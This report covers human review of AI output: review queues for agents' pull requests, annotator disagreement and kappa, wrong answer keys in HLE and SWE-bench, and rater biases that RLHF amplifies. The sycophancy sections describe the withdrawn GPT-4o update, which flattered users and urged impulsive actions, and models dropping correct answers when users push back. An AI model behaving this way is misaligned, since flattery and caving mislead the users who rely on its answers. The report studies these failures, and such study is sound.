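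Agents have since added to the load. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), a review of 50 documents on the subject, cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Maintainers of the programming language Rust counted 1,281 open pull requests, from people and agents together. A bad change used to take its author some work, but now most of the work falls on the reviewer. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, wrote that "agentic programming has eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" that had limited poor contributions. Some projects have restricted who can contribute instead of adding reviewers. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone whom a maintainer has not vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers.

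Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, reported the most dramatic delay, a 441 per cent rise in median review time between its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI use. The same table in Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* shows that pull requests merged per developer rose by only 16.2 per cent, though their size grew by 51.3 per cent. Review time can rise this much faster than volume when reviewers are near full capacity. In the simple queue, going from 8 to about 9.6 arrivals an hour would lengthen the average time by as much. But Faros has a commercial interest in reporting bottlenecks, because its product helps customers find them, so its figure needs support from independent data.

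Some evidence conflicts with this. DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, surveys developers every year. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that by the 2025 survey AI tools no longer delayed delivery, as they had a year earlier. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* adds that greater AI use was associated with more software delivered but less stable releases. Their analysis of comments from 1,110 Google engineers also found that time saved writing code was often spent checking it.

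*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month studied. Reviewers also looked at a smaller share of the agents' work, which may explain some of the speed. A project can avoid a review queue by reviewing less, so merge times alone cannot show whether its reviewers are keeping up.

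### Agents that stop for a person

An agent that needs approval during a task may have to wait several times before it finishes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who gave a figure, 68 per cent said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent said it ran fewer than five.

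The paper also states that 74 per cent of deployed agents rely mainly on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, and 52 per cent also named LLM judges. The result is good evidence that human checking was common in 2025, but weaker evidence that it was the main method in three-quarters of systems.

Frequent stops for human review can cancel most of the benefit of a faster agent. In a hypothetical task of 100 steps, an agent works for two minutes on each set of ten steps, then waits ten minutes for a person to review them. The task takes 120 minutes, of which the agent works for 20. An agent ten times as fast would still need 102 minutes.

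The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had mostly set such limits deliberately, because they valued reliable behaviour over autonomy. Many also did not need fast responses. Of 53 systems, 66 per cent could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the interviewed teams processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. One agent prepared requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, who had more important work to do. Interviewees said that agents taking minutes were still about ten times as fast as people.

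Review capacity limits volume even when delay is acceptable. A clinic that can wait until morning for a review still cannot send out more requests each day than its staff can check, unless they check less. Developers who supervise coding agents often check less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, most at one company, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortens each review, but the reviewer may miss whatever the tests don't cover, as well as any errors missed through tiredness or haste.

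### When slow review is worth the delay

Slow review can still be a good bargain where mistakes are expensive. Compared with releasing AI output unchecked, it pays if:

chance of a serious error × share of such errors caught × loss from each > cost of review + cost of delay

In GDPval, experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is at most about 2 per cent of all its outputs. An $86 review that caught every such error would pay for itself once the average loss exceeded about $4,700, leaving aside the cost of delay and the value of catching lesser faults. If the review caught only half of them, the average loss would have to exceed about $9,400. The loss from a wrong diagnosis could easily be higher than that, unlike the loss from a badly formatted slide.

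The argument therefore supports reviewing risky work carefully, but not putting all work in a single queue, where dangerous outputs wait behind harmless ones. Sending only some cases to people is attractive mainly because it shortens the wait for those cases. If a reviewer who receives 9.5 outputs an hour could safely let a quarter of them through unread, the average time for the rest to clear review would fall from two hours to about 21 minutes.

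How many errors the reviews catch also matters, but the software records don't show this. At the company that He and colleagues studied, there was much less human review, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Perhaps the lost reviews would have caught few errors, or automatic review caught the same ones. The loss of review may also have caused damage that reversals don't measure, such as service failures or code that is hard to maintain. Faros reports a 242.7 per cent rise in incidents per pull request among its customers, but this too is a vendor's figure.

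Developers also learn from reading one another's changes during code review, a benefit that error counts don't measure. One person Newman and colleagues interviewed was reluctant to hand reviews to an agent, calling review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Reviewers who approved changes without reading them would not get this benefit, however long the changes had waited.

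## Disagreement and random error in human labels

A human judgement may be wrong, and another person might have judged the same item differently. When two annotators disagree, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether either of them made a mistake.

### Why annotators disagree

An annotator who spends ten seconds on each comment will occasionally misread one, and would probably label it differently on a second look. Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. If a guide asks whether a comment is hostile but doesn't explain how to treat sarcasm, two careful people may label sarcastic comments differently every time. People can also understand a question the same way but hold different opinions. One annotator may prefer a short summary while another prefers a longer one that keeps a detail, and neither is wrong.

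The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Collecting more labels for each item helps with careless mistakes, and better instructions help with ambiguity. When labelers hold different opinions, there is no correct label, and a majority vote only shows which opinion is more common among the people the developer hired.

Reviewers can agree much more when the criteria are clear. For *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts examined 85 exam questions. They agreed well on whether a question was negatively worded, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.12 on which level of thinking a question tested, and all three chose the same level for just 11 questions. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same people judged the same questions.

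*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir et al., 2026) provides evidence of real differences in judgement. Two experts graded six models' answers to each of 413 business questions. Each expert scored the answers on five qualities, marked them against a checklist and ranked them by preference. Each expert's three rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. When two experts used the same method, their rankings had correlations of only 0.34 to 0.43, which means they put a given pair of answers in the same order about 70 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

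If slips had caused most of the disagreement, each expert's own rankings should have conflicted more. But an expert's opinion on one measure could have influenced the others, so asking the same experts to grade the answers again weeks later would be a better test. Experts agreed most on the checklist, which the question's author had written in advance, but even there agreement was modest.

### Cohen's kappa

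Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. If two people each choose the first of two answers half the time, they will agree on 50 per cent of items by chance.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, report a case of low agreement. To check an LLM judge, two of the researchers independently compared the same 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 60 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.21. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 49.4 per cent:

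(0.600 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) = 0.21

The two annotators agreed on 30 of 50 summary pairs, which is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement (a kappa of about 0.2). They did better on 50 comparisons of how helpful answers were, with 80 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.58. Both samples are small. The long-run agreement rate on summaries could plausibly be anywhere between about 46 and 72 per cent, so the true kappa could be close to zero or above 0.4. Low agreement is not unusual in this work. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63 per cent agreement for a helpfulness dataset that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, which would give a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement was 50 per cent.

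The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts agreed on 59 per cent of 210 Reddit posts, slightly less than in the summary case, yet their kappa was 0.34. Chance agreement was only about 38 per cent, as expected with more than two labels.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when a label is rare. Suppose two people each flag 5 items out of 100 as faulty, and they flag different ones. They agree on 90 items, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. The experts who reviewed the medical exam questions had low or negative kappas for several rare faults despite fairly high raw agreement. A project should therefore report both kappa and raw agreement.

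Disagreement between people also affects how to interpret a model's mistakes. In the Reddit study, the model Gemini-3-Flash differed from the experts' agreed labels on 46 per cent of the test posts that the experts had first disagreed about, and on 26 per cent of the others. Some of its errors on the disputed posts may be defensible readings that the experts decided against.

If every comparison has a right answer, agreement also gives a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose each annotator independently finds the right answer with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

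agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 60 per cent then implies that each annotator is right about 72 per cent of the time, and agreement of 80 per cent implies about 89 per cent. If some of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion, the annotators made fewer mistakes than these figures imply.

### How random errors weaken training

Suppose that people would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p if nobody slipped, and that annotators record the opposite choice in a share e of comparisons. The developer then sees:

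observed preference for A = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.72 + 0.02, or 74 per cent. Under the standard formula for reward models, a 90 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the two rewards, and a 74 per cent preference to a gap of about 1.05. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but the gap is less than half as large. In RLHF, the penalty for departing from the earlier version of the assistant is then about twice as large relative to that gap, unless the developer reduces the penalty.

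A developer who knows e can recover the true preference by running the formula backwards:

p = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any sampling error. For answers that are almost equally popular, the developer needs 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8 times, as many comparisons for the same precision. At the earlier price of $0.67 per comparison, the information from one error-free comparison therefore costs about $1.86. For a 90 per cent preference the factor is closer to six, because error-free labels would vary so little. If annotators are wrong 28 per cent of the time, as the agreement on summaries might imply, even almost equally popular answers need about five times as many comparisons.

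Enough data can compensate for much of the disagreement between raters. The experts in the business study often ranked the same answers differently, but Arnal and colleagues found that about 100 questions were typically enough to separate the average scores of adjacently ranked models with high statistical confidence.

Errors don't always cancel, however. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for graders who make the two possible mistakes at different rates:

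share marked correct = s × true accuracy + α × (1 − true accuracy)

Here s is the share of correct answers that graders accept, and α is the share of wrong answers they accept. If s is 95 per cent and α is 20 per cent, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time would score 65 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 87.5 per cent. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 22.5. Grading more answers would make these scores more precise but would not remove the distortion. To correct the scores, the developer needs separate estimates of s and α, for example from answers already known to be right or wrong.

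### What repeat labels buy

The usual way to reduce random errors is to ask several people and take the majority view. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2008 finding by Snow and colleagues that combined judgements from non-experts could match expert quality on several language tasks, which encouraged researchers to build many datasets this way. The paper also lists the choice of workers and the design of the task as critical to quality, so majority voting alone is not enough.

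Suppose each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time. Three annotators reach the right majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The table compares this case with one in which annotators are equally accurate but share some errors. In the second case, they all mislabel the same 20 per cent of items, and each independently labels 87.5 per cent of the rest correctly.

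| Annotators per item | Labelling cost | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 3× | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 5× | 83.7% | 78.7% |

With independent errors, two extra annotators raise accuracy by 8.4 percentage points and another two by 5.3, so the gain from additional labels shrinks. With shared errors, no number of annotators can raise accuracy above 80 per cent. Agreement rates do not reveal this limit. Two annotators with independent errors would agree on 58 per cent of items, while two with the shared errors would agree on 82.5 per cent, although all of them are equally accurate. Voting therefore cannot remove biases that annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers.

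Even when errors are independent, repeat labels may be a poor use of money. If the aim is to estimate which of two closely matched models people prefer, labelling three times as many pairs once each gives about 1.5 times as much information as taking a majority vote of three labels on each pair, for the same number of judgements. Voting makes more sense when the items themselves are expensive, or when each label has to be right, as in a test's answer key.

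A majority vote also counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability without knowing the right answers. In its common form, it starts by treating the majority labels as provisional answers. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each provisional answer. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats these two steps with the updated answers until the estimates barely change.

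The gain can be large when annotators differ in skill. Suppose one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. A simple majority is right 79 per cent of the time, less often than the best annotator alone. If the method estimates the error rates correctly, it gives the best annotator's label enough weight to override the other two and is right 90 per cent of the time.

The method requires annotators to label some of the same items. For the 3,800 TikTok comments that Hakimi and colleagues had only one person label, it could estimate each label's reliability but had no other label to combine it with. It also assumes that, given the true answer, one person's mistakes don't make another's more likely. If most annotators make the same error, the method will rate the person who avoids it as unreliable. It can also rate someone with a minority opinion as unreliable, because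 it counts that opinion as a mistake.

### Wrong answers in tests written by experts

Experts also make mistakes, and a wrong answer in a test's answer key affects the score of every model that takes the test. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted a question for human review only if leading models had failed it, and they didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

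Selecting questions that models fail tends to concentrate errors, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the official answer is wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, producing about 13,000 questions for review. If 3 per cent of the attempts had a wrong official answer and no model matched any of those answers, 16 per cent of the questions sent for review would have wrong answers.

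Several audits have since found similar or higher rates. The organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the public questions. In 2025 the company FutureHouse checked the answers to the chemistry and biology questions against the published literature and found about 29 per cent incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers then commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of 18 per cent, which would have been 25 per cent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. The organisers argue for using several reviewers because in some cases only one knew of an essential source, such as a decades-old paper. A simple majority vote could discard the right answer in such cases.

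Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 HLE physics questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to a question on metal fatigue, for example, depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would be marked wrong.

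Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole test using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the nearly three-quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong answers. On the text-only questions, models' scores generally rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Those gains imply that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the text-only set. The team works at Alibaba, whose models were among those tested, and it used models to help find the errors, so some corrections might favour answers that models tend to give.

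Software tests can pass wrong code and fail correct code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem report, and a model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts independently checked every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent), so at least 16 per cent of the full set is seriously flawed. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

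Three reviewers per task had not prevented this. They may all have missed the same flaws, since it is hard to foresee every correct solution that a test will reject. The new audit started from tasks that a capable model kept failing, which made such flaws easier to find.

Other tests in the same set are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and found that about one in five passing solutions from the 30 leading agents were wrong. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it to fifth place.

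OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of its 731 tasks were broken. Models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent. If the estimate is right, they passed at least about a tenth of all tasks despite those tasks being broken, perhaps because the tests were too weak or the model guessed an unstated requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

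These error rates matter more as models improve. When a model gets 30 per cent of questions right, most of its failures are probably genuine, but when it gets 90 per cent right, a large share of the remaining failures may come from faults in the test. In a January 2026 note, METR considers how to measure the length of tasks that a model can complete with 99 per cent reliability. The measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, and far less than 1 per cent label noise. A model that reliable would fail about three of the 300 tasks. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, they would add another six failures, and even a perfect model would score 98 per cent. METR would then have to conclude that no model could do tasks of any length with 99 per cent reliability.

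### Annotators who use language models

An annotator may also secretly have a language model do the work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models were fired for this. The project's internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The dismissals and rules don't show how common the practice is among such contractors.

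The measured rates of language model use come from online research participants, who work on some of the same platforms as annotators. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* cites a 2025 result that 34 per cent of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests language model use but does not prove it, since people also copy text for other reasons.

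*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used tests designed to distinguish people from AI agents. Between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents failed them on each of seven platforms, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for this false-alarm rate would mean that about 4 to 40 per cent of respondents were agents. These figures are for agents answering whole surveys, which is more extreme than a person asking a chatbot for help. AI use could also be lower for simple labels than for written answers, because people can often choose a label faster than they can consult a chatbot.

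Hidden use of a model is especially harmful to repeat labelling. If two of three annotators copy the same model's answer, they outvote the third, and the developer pays for three human judgements but gets the model's answer. If a random third of annotators did this, the model's answer would decide about a quarter of all three-person votes. The Dawid and Skene method could worsen the problem, because annotators who copy the same model agree with each other and so appear reliable.

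*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar effect when annotators use a model openly. Researchers collected more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions from 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to test models, the scores for some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who unknowingly tests a model against labels copied from a similar model could get similarly inflated scores.

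Researchers have tried to stop participants from using language models by disabling copy and paste, showing questions as images and telling them not to use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports that such measures reduce this use but don't end it. Use varies tenfold between survey platforms, which suggests that where a developer recruits may matter at least as much as these measures.

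## Shared human preferences that training amplifies

Averaging labels does not remove errors that most annotators make in the same direction. Collecting more labels only measures such an error more precisely, and training on those labels makes it more visible. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, points out that vague instructions can also cause shared errors if they lead all the annotators to answer a slightly different question from the one the developer meant.

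### How choosing the best answer amplifies a bias

Suppose annotators care about quality, but flattery also sways them:

rating = quality + 0.5 × flattery

Suppose also that quality and flattery vary independently from one answer to the next, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.118, and the best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer therefore gains:

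quality: 1.766 × 1 / 1.118 = 1.58

flattery: 1.766 × 0.5 / 1.118 = 0.79

Nobody asked for flattery, yet a typical chosen answer is more flattering than nearly four in five of the model's answers. Trying more answers increases both gains:

| Answers tried | Quality gain, unbiased ratings | Quality gain, biased ratings | Flattery gain, biased ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
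| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

If annotators made independent random errors of the same size instead of sharing a liking for flattery, one rating per answer would still give a quality gain of only 1.58, but the chosen answers would not share any unwanted trait. Averaging 25 ratings per answer would raise the gain to 1.76, almost as good as perfect judgement. If all 25 annotators like flattery, averaging their ratings leaves the gains at 1.58 for quality and 0.79 for flattery.

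RLHF has a similar effect. With a penalty of strength τ for departing from the earlier version of the model, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/τ), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. In this example, that raises average quality by 1/τ and average flattery by 0.5/τ, so halving the penalty doubles both increases.

The result depends on quality and flattery being independent. If flattering answers tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, choosing the highest-rated answer would not increase flattery, and with a stronger negative correlation it would reduce it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under light training, a behaviour becomes more common if, before training, the model's answers that show it earn higher rewards on average than those that don't. Under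 heavy training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change. Training has little to amplify if the model almost never shows the behaviour.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study, looked for its source in people's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness dataset, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive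 features, though not always the most predictive. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

In a second experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and five crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed and one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. It scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

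Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish deserved agreement with a user's claim from undeserved agreement. They used a language model to grade how much each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In the first dataset, from Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The third, Community Alignment, collected choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

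| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which a good answer should often do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. But they warn that a model could learn to link agreement in general with reward from examples in which agreement was right. They did not train models on the data, so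 they could not test this.

Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as their theory predicts. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that choosing answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds.

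Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on human comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of five families of small open models, from pre-training to release. Even models with only pre-training shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". After the same reply, the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had held most firmly.

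Models already gave in to users after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. Later training on comparisons reduced this behaviour in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Removing the bias from comparisons might therefore leave some sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The release finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

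The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 answers, doubling the weight on flattery from 0.5 to 1 would raise the gain in flattery from 0.79 to 1.25 and lower the gain in quality from 1.58 to 1.25.

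User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. But if users tend to reward agreement, a test based on their ratings will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that training does. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI relied on the users' response, a decision it later described as wrong.

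OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer seemed at the time, and a user may only later find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published how much each change contributed, so the role of user ratings is its informed judgement, not an experimental result. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

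### Length

People often choose the longer of two answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) analysed 49,865 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that the preferred answers were on average about 20 per cent longer than the others. Training can exaggerate this preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

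The preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, since a longer answer may explain more. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive. The preference becomes a problem when a reward model learns to favor length in general, because padding an answer is easier than improving it.

### Confident tone

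Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They secretly instructed models to answer either assertively or hesitantly, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
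| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most in them. The researchers' rates are rough because they checked only about 60 answers per version, and they knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large for small samples to explain. Hesitant answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer mistakes.

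The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers and look for several kinds of error. Judging by tone is quicker than checking facts, so paying for more time might reduce this bias as well as random mistakes.

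Tone also affected overall ratings, which correlated at 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. Llama 2, the one model in the comparison that Hosking and colleagues describe as trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than others of similar rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways too. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing, which is especially dangerous when reviewers lack the expertise to check them.

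### Formatting

Bold text and lists make an answer easier to scan, and may also make it look more thorough than it is. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. Of the five formatting features measured, bold text had the strongest link with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning, after the researchers controlled for the other formatting features and for which models wrote the answers. When they also controlled for length and language, the figure fell to 11 per cent, enough to shift an even contest to about 53 to 47.

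Longer answers usually contain more bold text and more lists, so the effects of length, bold and lists are hard to separate. The effect of lists nearly disappeared in the fuller analysis. The link between bold text and votes was much weaker when people voted after several exchanges instead of one. This may be because they had read more of the content, but users who continue a conversation may also differ in other ways.

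Not everyone prefers formatted answers. In a small test for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of formatted and plain answers and chose the formatted one 57 per cent of the time. With only 60 judgements, that result is consistent with no preference. Four of the five LLM judges in the study chose formatted answers much more often.

### Familiar phrasing

People also tend to favour familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to choose the answer to which a pre-trained model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A perfect reward model would reproduce this preference, and collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

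Reviewers may do no harm each time they choose a conventional answer, but amplifying that preference can leave a model with few other answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but training on comparisons reduced it. After the training on comparisons, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness produced answers that all meant the same thing. That may be welcome for factual questions, but not when someone wants ten ideas for a story.

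The French voters' preference for answers with more varied vocabulary does not necessarily contradict this. A one-standard-deviation lead in variety was associated with 16.8 per cent higher odds of winning, but that measure counts different words within one answer. An answer can use a rich vocabulary and still closely resemble the model's other answers.

Some preference for probable wording is also reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls when the wording is very predictable or very improbable. A developer who rewarded unusual wording for its own sake could get incoherent text.

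### Who the annotators are

One group of people may share a preference that another group doesn't, so the choice of annotators affects which biases a model learns. In a small survey of the contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues, 22 per cent of respondents were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Few of the eventual users of the model they helped train had any say in its training.

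Political views affect labels too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked Americans to rate how toxic posts were. More conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would therefore remove different posts than a filter trained on liberal annotators' labels. The labels that Hakimi and colleagues collected for hostility to immigrants could be skewed in a similar way if their six annotators shared a political leaning.

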